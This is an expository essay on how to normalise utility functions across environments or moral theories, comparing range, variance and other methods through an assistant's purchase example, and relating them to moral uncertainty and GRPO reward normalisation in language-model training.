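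They argue against using the range by comparing two other shapes of utility function. A bipolar function puts every option in one of two groups, with little or no difference within each group. An outlier function makes most options roughly equal, with a few that are extremely good or extremely bad. Suppose that with 100 options, the bipolar function puts 50 at 0 and 50 at 100, while the outlier function puts one at 0, one at 100 and the rest close to 50. Range normalisation gives them the same scale. In most decisions, the available options then differ very little on the outlier function, but often differ by the full range on the bipolar function. The standard deviation is 50 for the bipolar function and about 7 for the outlier function, so variance normalisation gives a unit of the outlier function about seven times as much weight as a unit of the bipolar function.

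Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the problem with Sophie, who has 1% confidence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism. On her utilitarian theory, value ranges from that of ten billion lives of agony to that of ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation sets the wrongness of the lie on the absolutist theory equal to the whole utilitarian range. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, that range is 20 billion lives, and saving a family of four is worth one five-billionth of it. Sophie should then tell the murderer the truth unless her confidence in absolutism is below about one in five billion, a conclusion they find incredible.

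The example is a convincing objection to normalising by range, but normalising by variance might not permit Sophie to lie either. Suppose that half of all options break the absolutist rule, that a small fraction q of options reach the utilitarian extremes of plus or minus ten billion lives, and that the others differ very little. The extremes still dominate the standard deviation because it squares distances, so Sophie may lie only if q is below about four in ten quadrillion. With the mean absolute difference, she may lie if q is below about one in 100 million. This is some reason to prefer measures that give outliers less weight than the variance does.

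Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't think that such cases can decide between variance, the mean absolute difference and the median deviation. They observe that the median deviation gives bipolar functions less weight than the other two. This also happens in the purchase example, where the country function is bipolar and the median deviation gives the lowest exchange rate. They offer two more formal arguments for choosing between the three.

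### Distance from indifference

A constant utility function, which gives every option the same utility, has no influence on a decision. The first argument therefore measures a function's influence by its distance from the nearest constant function.

With two options, we can draw each function as a point whose coordinates are the utilities of the first and second options. The indifferent functions, which give both options the same utility, form a diagonal line. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the points (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1) as examples. Their distances from the diagonal are about 3.5, 0.7 and 2.1. To give the three functions equal influence, we stretch or shrink them until these distances are equal.

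The same construction works for any finite number n of options. Each function is a point in n-dimensional space, and the nearest indifferent function gives every option the mean utility. The distance between the two is the square root of Σ(uᵢ − ū)², which is √n times the standard deviation. In the purchase example, the distances are √6,080 in town and √120 in the country, or about 78 and 11. Their ratio is 7.12, as before, so making the distances equal requires normalising by variance.

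This result assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by adding up the absolute differences between coordinates, the nearest indifferent function gives every option the median utility, and equal distances require equal total absolute deviations from the median. If distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the nearest indifferent function gives every option the utility halfway between the best and worst. The distance is then half the range, so the same argument supports range normalisation.

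We can define an infinite family of measures of spread by raising each difference to a power k, adding the results and taking the k-th root. The median deviation corresponds to k = 1, the standard deviation to k = 2, and the range to the limit as k grows. For the user's purchase, λ rises from 5 at k = 1 to 7.12 at k = 2, about 7.9 at k = 3 and about 8.3 at k = 4, and approaches 10 as k grows. The better purchase changes between k = 3 and k = 4.

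Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that straight-line distance (k = 2) isn't obviously correct. They note that it is the only distance in the family that treats all directions in the space equally, and that the argument at least excludes the two methods based on the mean. Mathematical elegance still seems a weak basis for a practical decision such as whether to buy a theatre subscription.

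### The value of a vote

Their second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote will decide an election. Suppose we have a combined utility function for a group of theories, and we add a tiny amount of confidence, ε, in one more theory, T. This can reverse the ranking of two options x and y only if they were nearly tied, to within about ε times |T(x) − T(y)|. For small ε, the chance of such a near tie is proportional to |T(x) − T(y)|. If this difference is 80 for one pair of options and 20 for another, T is four times as likely to change the ranking of the first pair. If we add up these chances over all pairs, theories have equal chances of changing the decision when their mean absolute differences are equal.

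But changing a decision matters more, according to a theory, if more is at stake. The amount gained is |T(x) − T(y)|, and the chance of changing the ranking is proportional to the same gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the squared gap. The average squared gap is proportional to the variance, so equal expected gains require equal variances. In the purchase example, the squared gaps between the ten pairs of options add up to 30,400 in town and 600 in the country. Setting 600λ² equal to 30,400 gives λ = 7.12.

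Gains must be measured in some unit, and each theory's unit is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore require the gains to be measured with the same normalisation used to make decisions. They prove that variance normalisation is the only method that meets this condition and gives all theories equal expected gains. They prefer this version of the argument because it considers both the chance of success and the value of succeeding. Their preferred version of the geometric argument also leads to variance normalisation, so they tentatively conclude that it is the best of the statistical methods.

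The proof makes several assumptions about what we expect before we add the new theory. The probabilities of combined functions must vary smoothly and cover almost every function, and the chance of changing a decision must stay within certain bounds. The chance that an option is available must not depend on which other options are available. Finally, relabelling the options must not change the probabilities, so every option is equally likely to rank first.

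The last assumption is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the other theories, but the assistant knows both columns. It can see that a radio doesn't beat the bicycle at any exchange rate, and that the only close choice is between the bicycle and the theatre subscription. If we count only the gaps between these two, which are 80 in town and 10 in the country, λ is 8 and they tie. Variance normalisation therefore breaks the tie only by counting gaps that involve things the assistant would never buy.

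An assistant usually makes many decisions. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) adapted variance normalisation to systems that learn to take sequences of actions. Each theory has a function that scores an action by its immediate and later results. Ecoffet and Lehman scale the scores using the variance across the available actions, averaged over time. If the variance is 100 in half the steps and 4 in the rest, the average is 52. The same scaling applies at every step, so a theory keeps more influence over the steps where its scores vary more.

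### Adding zero-one utilities

Economists have found an independent argument for normalising by range. No rule for combining people's preferences can satisfy all of Kenneth Arrow's conditions. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens weakened those conditions, chiefly so that the strength of people's preferences could matter, and showed that only one rule satisfies the weaker version. That rule scales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds the utilities up. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that they assumed the options include each person's best and worst in a "universal" set.

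*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives the same rule from simpler axioms. It uses an example by Pearce to explain why a comparison of two options should depend on other options. Four of five children prefer x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness, and only y will cure it. If we count only preferences between x and y, x wins four to one. Adding options in which one of the other children dies shows how little the extra toy matters by comparison.

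In one version, they require the combined ranking to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and to respect unanimous preferences. Exchanging two people's preferences must not change the ranking, and preferences about unavailable options must not affect it. The last axiom is that adding or removing comparable options must not change how the other options rank. They call an option comparable if each person considers it exactly as good as some lottery over the other available options, though the lottery can differ between people.

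We can apply these axioms to the purchase by treating the user's town and country selves as two people. Suppose at first that the assistant can buy only the theatre subscription or the garden plot. The town self prefers the subscription and the country self prefers the plot. Swapping the two selves' preferences has the same effect as swapping the names of the options, so the options must tie, which means that λ is 10.

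We now add the bicycle and the radios. In town, each is as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of the subscription and an 80% chance of the garden plot. In the country, the bicycle is as good as the garden plot, and the radios are as good as the subscription. They are all comparable, so the subscription and the garden plot still tie. The bicycle is better than the garden plot in town and equally good in the country, so it is better overall than both the garden plot and the subscription.

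With only the subscription and the garden plot, variance normalisation would also give λ = 10. The rate falls to 7.12 when we add the other three options. Someone who prefers variance must therefore reject the axiom about comparable options. They could argue that the extra options reveal the shape of each function, and that we need this information to give the functions equal influence. But I find it hard to see why that shape should matter when the assistant only has to make one purchase.

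*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) derives the rule from axioms about trade-offs between probabilities. Suppose the assistant could shift one percentage point of probability from the worst option to the best, either in town or in the country. At λ = 10, the two shifts are equally valuable. At λ = 7.12, the shift in the country is worth 71% as much as the shift in town. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) extends the approach to people who also disagree about probabilities. The resulting rule averages their beliefs and adds their zero-one utilities.

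Range normalisation and a money anchor can rank the same options differently. Peitler and Schlag describe a firm that can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Separate prices give students a benefit of $10,000 and adults $61,250, while the single price gives them $2,500 and $80,000, so the single price is better in total dollars. But if we divide each group's benefit by what it would get if the product were free, separate prices give both groups 0.25, while the single price gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, separate prices are then better.

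They also apply the rule to one person's successive selves. Suppose someone divides a sum of money between two periods, and the utility of spending in each period is the square root of the amount spent. The first self cares equally about both periods, and the second cares only about the second period. Adding their zero-one utilities puts 85% of the money in the second period, because both selves want money spent then. Adding their utilities without normalising them would already put 80% there, so most of the effect comes from the adding. An assistant could similarly count its user's later life in the country twice if the user's town function already included some concern for it.

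*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects reasons for normalising. One is that nobody can gain influence by multiplying all their utilities by a large number. Normalising would therefore stop Bob's two selves, in the earlier conspiracy theory example, from outbidding each other. But people can still gain by misreporting how much they like some options relative to others. If the user hid their liking for the garden plot in the country, variance normalisation would give λ = 8.7 instead of 7.12, and the assistant would buy the bicycle. A fitting error in the garden plot's utility would have the same effect even if the user were honest.

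Aziz also describes a guarantee that doesn't depend on the true exchange rate. If an option achieves, say, 90% of the highest possible total of normalised utilities, no other option can be more than a ninth better for everyone at once. This excludes the radios, but the theatre subscription and the bicycle both pass easily, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

Armstrong had worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, and came to a different conclusion. He wrote that they had found no method that was clearly better in every way, but that the range, which he called the "dumbest" method, had the best formal properties. Like variance, it treats a function and its mirror image alike. It also isn't affected by duplicated options or irrelevant information, and he considered sensitivity to irrelevant information a serious problem for variance and the mean absolute difference.

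For example, suppose the assistant will face one of two equally likely choices. The first matters only to the town function and the second only to the country function. The assistant makes one plan that covers both. Now suppose that before the first choice it will see a form printed in either blue or black ink, with equal probability. It can plan a different action for each colour, even though the colour doesn't matter. Many of the new plans do well with one colour and badly with the other, so their expected values on the town function are near the middle. The town function's standard deviation over all plans shrinks by a factor of √2, and λ falls by about 30%. The range stays the same, because the best and worst plans have the same values as before.

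One practical advantage of variance is that an assistant can estimate it from a sample of options, as a reader of Armstrong's post pointed out. To calculate the range, the assistant has to find the best and worst options, which a sample will often miss.

### The random dictator

Armstrong later proposed another method in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). He still liked mean-max normalisation, but the random chooser troubled him. It isn't clear what choosing at random means when an option can be carried out in several ways, and a random choice may be one that no function would recommend. He replaced the random chooser with a random dictator, which picks one of the functions at random and takes that function's best option. The spread of a function is then the gap between its best option's utility and its expected utility under the random dictator.

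In the purchase example, the town function's favourite is the theatre subscription, while the bicycle and the garden plot tie as the country function's favourite. If the dictator breaks the tie by choosing the bicycle, the bicycle's expected utility is 60 in town and 5 in the country. The gaps are 40 and 5, so λ is 8 and the bicycle ties with the theatre subscription. If the dictator chooses the garden plot instead, the gaps are 50 and 5, so λ is 10 and the bicycle ranks first. The result therefore depends on which of the two the dictator would buy, even though the user likes them equally in the country.

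The tie at λ = 8 occurs because the two functions' favourites always tie under this method when the functions are equally likely. Each gap is then half the difference between the utilities a function gives to its own favourite and to the other's favourite, and dividing by the gaps makes these differences equal. The method therefore gives a choice only when some third option beats both favourites.

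It can be good at finding such compromises. Suppose each of three environments has its own favourite option worth 1, a compromise is worth ½ in all three, and everything else is worth 0. All three functions have the same gap, so the compromise has a total of 1.5 against 1 for each favourite. The random dictator would never choose it. Armstrong used a general version of this example to answer a reader who worried that the method would overlook everyone's second choice.

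The main weakness Armstrong identified is double counting. If one environment is more likely, the dictator follows its function more often, which gives that function a smaller gap and therefore a larger multiplier. The assistant then multiplies by the probability again. With two functions, this squares the odds, so 3 to 2 counts as 9 to 4. Suppose the chance of town is 54% and the dictator would buy the garden plot for the country. The method then gives λ = 8.5, which makes the theatre subscription the better choice. With the rate of 10 from equal odds, the bicycle would have been better.

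Similar environments reinforce each other in the same way. If the user might live in one town or any of nine villages, all equally likely, and the dictator buys a bicycle for every village, one village unit is worth 72 town units instead of 8. This is on top of the influence the villages already have from being more numerous. Armstrong mentions possible fixes but says they all make the result jump in some cases. He wasn't sure how serious the problem was.

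### No common zero

All of these methods determine a unit, which is enough for the purchase before the move. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that their theory requires only differences to be comparable, so the means don't need to be equal. Comparing levels requires a separate assumption about the zeros.

With λ = 10, the rate from range normalisation, where the user should live depends on which options in the two environments we assume are equally good. If the worst options are equally good, c is 0 and the best country option is worth 100 town units, the same as the best town option. If the average options are equally good, c is −8, the best country option is worth 92, and the user should live in town. If the median options are equally good, c is 20, the best country option is worth 120, and the user should live in the country.

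This assumption can be easy to miss in zero-one scores because they look complete. An analyst who sets the best option in each environment to 1 and the worst to 0 is assuming that the best life in town is exactly as good as the best life in the country, though the equal scores can look like a finding.

In *How to standardize (if you must)*, D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017) studied how to compare numbers from different contexts. They proved that, under certain conditions, a standardised score can use at most two summary statistics, such as a mean and a standard deviation or a minimum and a range. The choice of statistics is subjective. They describe such a score as measuring a number's standing within its context. For example, mathematicians publish less than experimental physicists, but a standardised score can show that a particular mathematician publishes a lot for their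 field.

In the same way, the theatre subscription is 1.95 standard deviations above the average in town, and the bicycle is 1.22 above the average in the country. The subscription stands out more among the town options, but that doesn't make life in town better. If the country house lost its running water and every outcome there became 50 units worse, the user's preferences between the five purchases could stay the same, and the standardised scores would not change.

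An AI that chose its user's environment by these scores could do a lot of harm. Suppose the only two options in a prison cell are having a blanket and not having one. The blanket scores 1 because it is the best option in the cell, while the bicycle in town scores 0.2. An AI that maximised the score would put its user in the cell with a blanket rather than in town with a bicycle.

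## Choosing the set of options to normalise over

The exchange rates in the last section counted each of the five purchases once, and a different list of purchases would have given different rates. Range normalisation needs only a list of options, but the other methods also need a weight for each one, because a mean or variance depends on how often each value occurs.

Suppose a second theatre subscription, identical to the first, goes on sale. Or suppose the shop stops selling radios, which the assistant would never have bought. The table shows λ under each method. As before, the bicycle is the better purchase when λ is above 8.

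| Method | Original five | Second theatre subscription added | Both radios removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean-max | 11.3 | 8.5 | 18 |
| Min-mean | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Variance | 7.12 | 8.63 | 9.17 |
| Mean absolute difference | 6.67 | 9.25 | 10 |
| Median deviation | 5 | 9 | 10 |

With the original list, the last three methods favour the theatre subscription. Either change makes all three favour the bicycle. Adding a second subscription weakens the case for the first because it puts another option at the top of the town column. This increases the spread in town, so each town unit counts for less. A bicycle shop could therefore make these methods favour the bicycle by advertising another theatre subscription. A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* pointed out that someone can exploit any method that uses a list of possible actions by choosing what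 goes on the list.

Range normalisation gives 10 in all three columns, but it is sensitive to extreme options. If we add a drum kit that scores 0 in town and −10 in the country, because the neighbours there complain, the range in the country doubles to 20 and λ falls to 5. The theatre subscription then wins, even though the only change was to add an option that nobody wants.

### Duplicates and irrelevant distinctions

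Armstrong proposed two tests for these methods. The first is that removing an option should not change the scale if another option has the same utility under every function. Of the five methods he compared, only range normalisation passes. The median deviation, which he left out, also fails, as the table shows. His later random dictator method passes because it depends only on the value of each function's highest-utility option.

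We could repair the other methods by making duplicates share a weight. If each theatre subscription gets half the weight of the other items, λ under variance normalisation goes back to 7.12. But someone must then decide what counts as a duplicate. The two radios are different products with identical utilities, so by the same rule they should have shared a weight from the beginning, which gives λ = 7.68. Two subscriptions with slightly different seats are not exact duplicates, so the rule would give them full weights and bring back most of the problem.

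The second test concerns distinctions that do not affect any utility function, such as the colour of the ink in the earlier example. Planning a separate action for each colour leaves the best, worst and average values unchanged, so range, mean-max and min-mean normalisation all pass.

Normalising by variance or by the mean absolute difference fails because irrelevant observations change the scale. If the assistant sees one of n equally likely colours before acting, the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √n. If it could see any of a hundred irrelevant shades before acting in town, dividing by the standard deviation would make one unit of town utility count ten times as much.

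This result depends on treating whole plans as the options, as Armstrong does. We could instead calculate the variance within each decision and average it over all decisions, as Ecoffet and Lehman do. Half the decisions would come with blue ink and half with black, but the variance across actions would be the same in both, so the colour would make no difference. Variance normalisation can therefore pass the second test, but not the first.

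### One decision or many

So far we have normalised over the options in a single decision, which is called narrow normalisation. Broad normalisation uses the options from all the decisions that might arise, and applies one scale to all of them. Lockhart's rule for moral theories is narrow, because it sets the value of the best action "in a situation" equal across theories, and does the same for the worst.

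Narrow normalisation is easier to use, but it erases differences in stakes. Suppose the assistant also has to choose between two coats before the move. The user would prefer the first by 50 units in town and the second by 1 unit in the country. With only two options, every method in the table makes the two gaps equal, so λ is 50. The coats tie if the environments are equally likely, and if the chance of the country is 51%, the assistant buys the second coat. It would do the same if the gap in the country were a thousandth of a unit. With two options, narrow normalisation always picks the one preferred in the likelier environment.

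It can also produce cycles. For example, a user might rank three options a, b, c in one environment, b, c, a in a second and c, a, b in a third, with all three environments equally likely. When the choice is between two options, each environment in effect has one vote, so a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. Whichever option the assistant has bought, it would prefer another, and it might pay a small fee for each exchange until it owned the first option again. Voting theorists call this pattern Condorcet's paradox.

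*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that every narrow statistical method can produce such cycles. Its example has three moral theories with these values:

| Option | First theory (40%) | Second theory (30%) | Third theory (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In pairwise choices, B beats A with 70% of the confidence, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%. All three theories have the same spread over the three options, so normalising once over the whole table can leave the numbers unchanged. A then has an expected value of 0.9, B has 1.0 and C has 1.1. Because each option has a single expected value on this fixed scale, the ranking can't form a cycle.

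Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the cycles as a reason to prefer broad normalisation, though not necessarily a decisive one. They put more weight on a narrow method's inability to represent differences in stakes. Whether to tell a particular lie, for example, might matter very little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian.

Their version of broad normalisation takes the expected spread over all the sets of options a person might face. It weights each set by the person's "fundamental prior", the probability that person would give it before seeing any evidence. They avoid normalising over every conceivable option at once, partly because on many moral views an option's value depends on the alternatives. For example, rescuing one child is admirable unless one could have rescued two just as easily.

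The assistant would have to guess what else it will be asked to decide. In the purchase example, the variance is 1,216 in town and 24 in the country. Suppose that half of all decisions resemble this one and that the other half have a variance of 100 in both places. The average variance is then 658 in town and 62 in the country, so λ is 3.3 and the assistant buys the theatre subscription. If the other half instead have a variance of 1,000 in town and 4 in the country, the averages are 1,108 and 14, so λ is 8.9 and it buys the bicycle.

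Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that people will often have little idea where an option falls among all possible options, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, which is separate from giving a practical procedure. That is a fair answer for a theory of moral uncertainty, but the assistant needs a procedure. It could use its record of past decisions as a rough substitute for the prior if it has served the user for long enough in both environments.

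### Learning something new

A broad scale fixed in advance can give strange results when new information arrives. Wei Dai raised this problem with Armstrong, using the example of someone unsure how large the universe is. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, far more is at stake in a universe that can support more lives.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe can support a million times as many lives as it otherwise would. If total utilitarianism has a range of 1 in the smaller universe, its expected range is about 10,000, and we divide its utilities by that. Another theory has a range of 1 either way. If the universe is large, about 100 times as much is at stake under total utilitarianism as under the other theory, and the person will put nearly all their effort into it. If the universe is small, only about a ten-thousandth as much is at stake under total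 utilitarianism, and they will almost entirely ignore it.

Armstrong suggested normalising separately for each possible size. Total utilitarianism then has a range of 1 at both sizes, but a life in the large universe counts for a millionth as much as a life in the small one. A total utilitarian who didn't know the size would rather save 1,000 lives if the universe is large (10 expected lives) than one life if it is small (0.99 expected lives). The separately normalised function reverses this preference, so it no longer represents the theory. Armstrong noticed this penalty on the theory in large universes but left the problem open.

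The assistant can face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose there is an even chance that the user's village has a lake. If it does, the user could also have a boat, worth 90 in the country and nothing in town, which would raise the range in the country from 10 to 90. The expected range is 50, so range normalisation gives λ = 2. The assistant then finds out there is no lake. If it keeps λ at 2, it buys the theatre subscription, but if it normalises again, λ rises to 10 and it buys the bicycle.

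An assistant that plans to normalise again can therefore foresee making a choice that is wrong on its present scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the fundamental prior instead of current beliefs to avoid such conflicts. Keeping λ fixed also seems more sensible here, because the absence of a lake is no evidence about how much the user wants a bicycle. But λ was 2 only because a lake was possible, which was no evidence about that either. An assistant that had checked a map before its first calculation would have started with λ = 10.

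Armstrong accepted that normalising at different times gives different answers, and proposed normalising once and keeping the result. A commenter replied that people would almost certainly regret this, which suggested a flaw in the idea. Armstrong thought the problem was unavoidable for any method based on expected future values. One function might depend almost entirely on what happens tomorrow, and another on whether a person repeats the same action every day for ten years. Normalising them today would give a very different comparison from normalising them in two days' time. We could pick an idealised moment in the past, but that choice is also arbitrary.

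The commenter also questioned whose abilities should determine the options. For someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness, the range of possible utilities is roughly eight billion times larger with control of all its resources than with one person's share. For someone with sharply diminishing returns, the ratio might be only 2 or 100. An AI that normalised over what each person could achieve would infer different values for two people who differed only in ability.

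Including an option that nobody will choose can leave the person who wants it worse off. A preference utilitarian, who thinks we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, gave an example online in 2025. Everybody in a population wants food, with diminishing returns, and one person also badly wants a pet elephant. Nobody provides the elephant because it would take too much food. But the wish for it increases the spread of that person's utility function, so normalising gives all their other wishes less weight, and they receive less food than their neighbours. If two people share the food, their utility is logarithmic in the amount, and the elephant doubles one person's spread, that person gets a third of the food instead of half.

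Similarly, suppose the user would love a horse in the country but can't afford one. If the horse scores 100 in the country and 0 in town, range normalisation gives λ = 1, and the user loses the bicycle because they also want a horse.

The poster considered giving no weight to outcomes that aren't going to happen. This would remove the elephant, but an optimiser that can predict its own decision knows that only one outcome will happen. Every function would then be scaled by that one outcome, so anything the optimiser chose would look equally good. The assistant can leave out the horse because the user can't afford it whatever the assistant decides, but it can't leave out the theatre subscription just because it expects to buy the bicycle.

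### Normalising within each prompt

AI developers already use narrow variance normalisation on a large scale. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for training language models to reason. The model generates a group of answers to each prompt, and a checker gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which removes any constant specific to the prompt. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the scale depends only on the answers to that prompt.

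If a fraction p of the answers are right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so normalising changes the gap between a right and a wrong answer from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The new gap is 2 when half the answers are right, 4.6 at 95% and about 10 at 99%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with only two answers per prompt, normalising keeps only the sign of the difference in reward, even when rewards can take many values. The size of the difference is lost, as it was with the two coats.

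Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticised this as a "question-level difficulty bias", because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. They note that reinforcement learning usually normalises over a broader set, the whole batch of training data. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of each answer. Dividing by length had weakened the penalty for long wrong answers.

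Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. Dr. GRPO kept about the same accuracy and made wrong answers much shorter. This is good evidence against dividing by length, but it is little evidence about dividing by the standard deviation, because they removed both divisions together and the clearest improvement was in length.

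Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, isolated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Without the division, the expected size of a prompt's update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the prompt's success rate, so prompts with mixed results have the most influence. With the division and a large group, it is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A prompt at 50% then has 2.3 times the influence of one at 95%, instead of 5.3 times. They applied these formulas to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates. The division raised the share of training that went to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%.

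The shift is smaller with the groups developers use. If the model answers a prompt correctly 99% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be right 92% of the time. The standard deviation is then 0 and the prompt has no effect. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, Bay and Yearick found that the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

Small groups also give biased estimates of the success rate on the prompts they do include. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the groups of eight that contain both right and wrong answers have an average success rate of about 15%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the resulting error but doesn't remove it.

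The extra weight on hard prompts can be useful. In the simulation, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached a success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so improving one could not make another worse. The division also at least doubles every update unless the developer lowers the learning rate, and the larger updates may account for part of the difference. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) proves that the division speeds up learning under certain conditions. It predicts a benefit while the prompts still differ from one another, but little gain once only a few similar ones remain.

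Tests on language models have mostly found small effects. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that normalising within prompts, normalising over the batch and not rescaling at all performed similarly, and chose the batch as marginally better and theoretically sound. *Magistral* (2025) also reports no significant difference, and its developer, Mistral, normalised over small batches to avoid the difficulty bias. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model trained without either division scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. That difference is about as large as the one between the two runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found the clearest gain from not dividing by the standard deviation, which raised the average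 score for expressing uncertainty faithfully by 0.06.

The effects may be small because getting better at one prompt usually doesn't make the model much worse at another. Bay and Yearick point out that training with or without the division has the same goal, a model that solves every prompt. The weights change which prompts the model learns first, and they affect the final result only if training stops early or if there is a trade-off between prompts. Similarly, λ doesn't matter if the assistant can buy one thing for town and another for the country.

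Weights should matter more when one answer has to satisfy several rewards, as one purchase has to serve two environments. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and for using the required format. With standard GRPO, the model used the correct format 76% of the time. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its accuracy barely changed, but it never used the correct format. The GDPO method, which normalises each reward separately before combining them, produced the correct format 81% of the time and the highest accuracy of the three.

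## How far the parallel with moral uncertainty holds

Much of the work on normalisation comes from philosophers studying how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is right. For example, a person might be 80% confident in the common-sense view that they may mostly spend their money as they like, and 20% confident in Peter Singer's view that they ought to give much of it to the very poor. The most widely suggested rule is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness on a theory is the overall strength of the reasons to choose it if that theory is true. For each option, the person multiplies its choice-worthiness on each theory by their confidence in that theory and adds up the results. They then pick the option with the highest total.

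The purchase before the move has the same form:

| Moral uncertainty | One person in several environments |
|---|---|
| Moral theory | Environment |
| Confidence in the theory | Probability of the environment |
| Choice-worthiness of an option | Utility of an option |
| Intertheoretic comparison | Exchange rate λ |

Each moral theory's choice-worthiness numbers also have an arbitrary zero and unit, so a morally uncertain person has no way to convert one theory's numbers to another's scale, for the same reason that the assistant can't convert between environments.

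*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives an example with two equally credible theories. The first scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 90 and 100. If the raw scores are averaged, C beats B by 50 to 49.5. Lockhart's "principle of equity among moral theories" is range normalisation within a single decision. It rescales the second theory's scores to 0, 9 and 10, so B wins with an average of 9, while A and C each get 5.

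### Anchoring on what theories share

Anchors also have a counterpart in moral uncertainty. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli suggested finding two options whose difference in value is the same on both moral theories, and using that difference as the common unit. The difference serves as an anchor, like the step from the kettle to the mattress.

The difficulty is knowing when two theories agree on the size of a difference. Sepielli proposed that if the ratio between two differences is the same on both theories, then each difference is the same size on both. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show that this gives inconsistent results. They compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. In their example, the utilitarian value of a life is its length in years and the prioritarian value is the square root of its length.

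Suppose Annie and Betty are both 16, and each will live nine more years if someone saves her. On both utilitarianism and prioritarianism, saving the second person adds as much value as saving the first, so the proportions match. Each rescue adds 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit, so the exchange rate is 9. If Annie and Betty are 64, the proportions match again and each rescue still adds 9 utilitarian units, but it adds only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, prioritarian units, so the exchange rate is about 16.5. Sepielli withdrew the proposal because of this objection.

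An assistant would make the same mistake if it trusted anchors because their proportions matched. The values of the kettle, the lamp and the mattress could stay in the same proportions even if all three had changed together.

Christian Tarsney proposed anchoring on a shared kind of reason instead. If one theory values pleasure and beauty and another values beauty and knowledge, we should presume that beauty matters equally in both unless something explains a difference. Such presumptions can conflict when there are three theories or three environments. Suppose a swim is as good as a concert in town, a concert is as good as a walk in the village, and a walk is as good as two swims at the seaside. If each activity kept its value everywhere, one swim would be worth two. An assistant with three or more environments can use such loops to find anchors that have shifted.

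Tarsney replies that someone who thinks a value differs between theories needs a belief that explains why. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this assumes there is a default comparison to depart from, which the sceptic denies. An assistant has a further reason for caution, because it fitted separate functions in response to evidence that its user's values do change.

### Average and total utilitarianism

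The choice of anchor can determine a decision by itself. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average well-being, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average well-being. If the average starts at 1, it falls to ½, while the total rises from 6 billion to 12 billion.

In a world with only one person, the average and the total are the same, so it seems natural to equate the theories there. On that scale, the policy gains 6 billion units on the total view and loses half a unit on the average view. Someone uncertain between the two views should therefore support the policy unless they are more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view, a conclusion Hedden finds crazy.

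But we could equate the theories in a world with n people instead. Giving one of them an extra unit of well-being adds 1 to the total and 1/n to the average, so one unit of average well-being must count as n units of total well-being. Hedden's policy breaks even at n = 12 billion for a person with equal confidence in both theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* considers n = 10¹⁰⁰, in which case the person should oppose the policy unless their confidence in the average view is below about one in 10⁹⁰.

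Hedden argues that no choice of n solves the problem. Even with n set at 12 billion, if the population rose to 24 trillion and average well-being still halved, the gain on the total view would be about 2,000 times the loss on the average view. If the population rose only to 12.006 billion, the loss would be 2,000 times the gain. This is not clearly a defect, since much more is at stake for the total view in the first case than in the second. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept that the total view often dominates.

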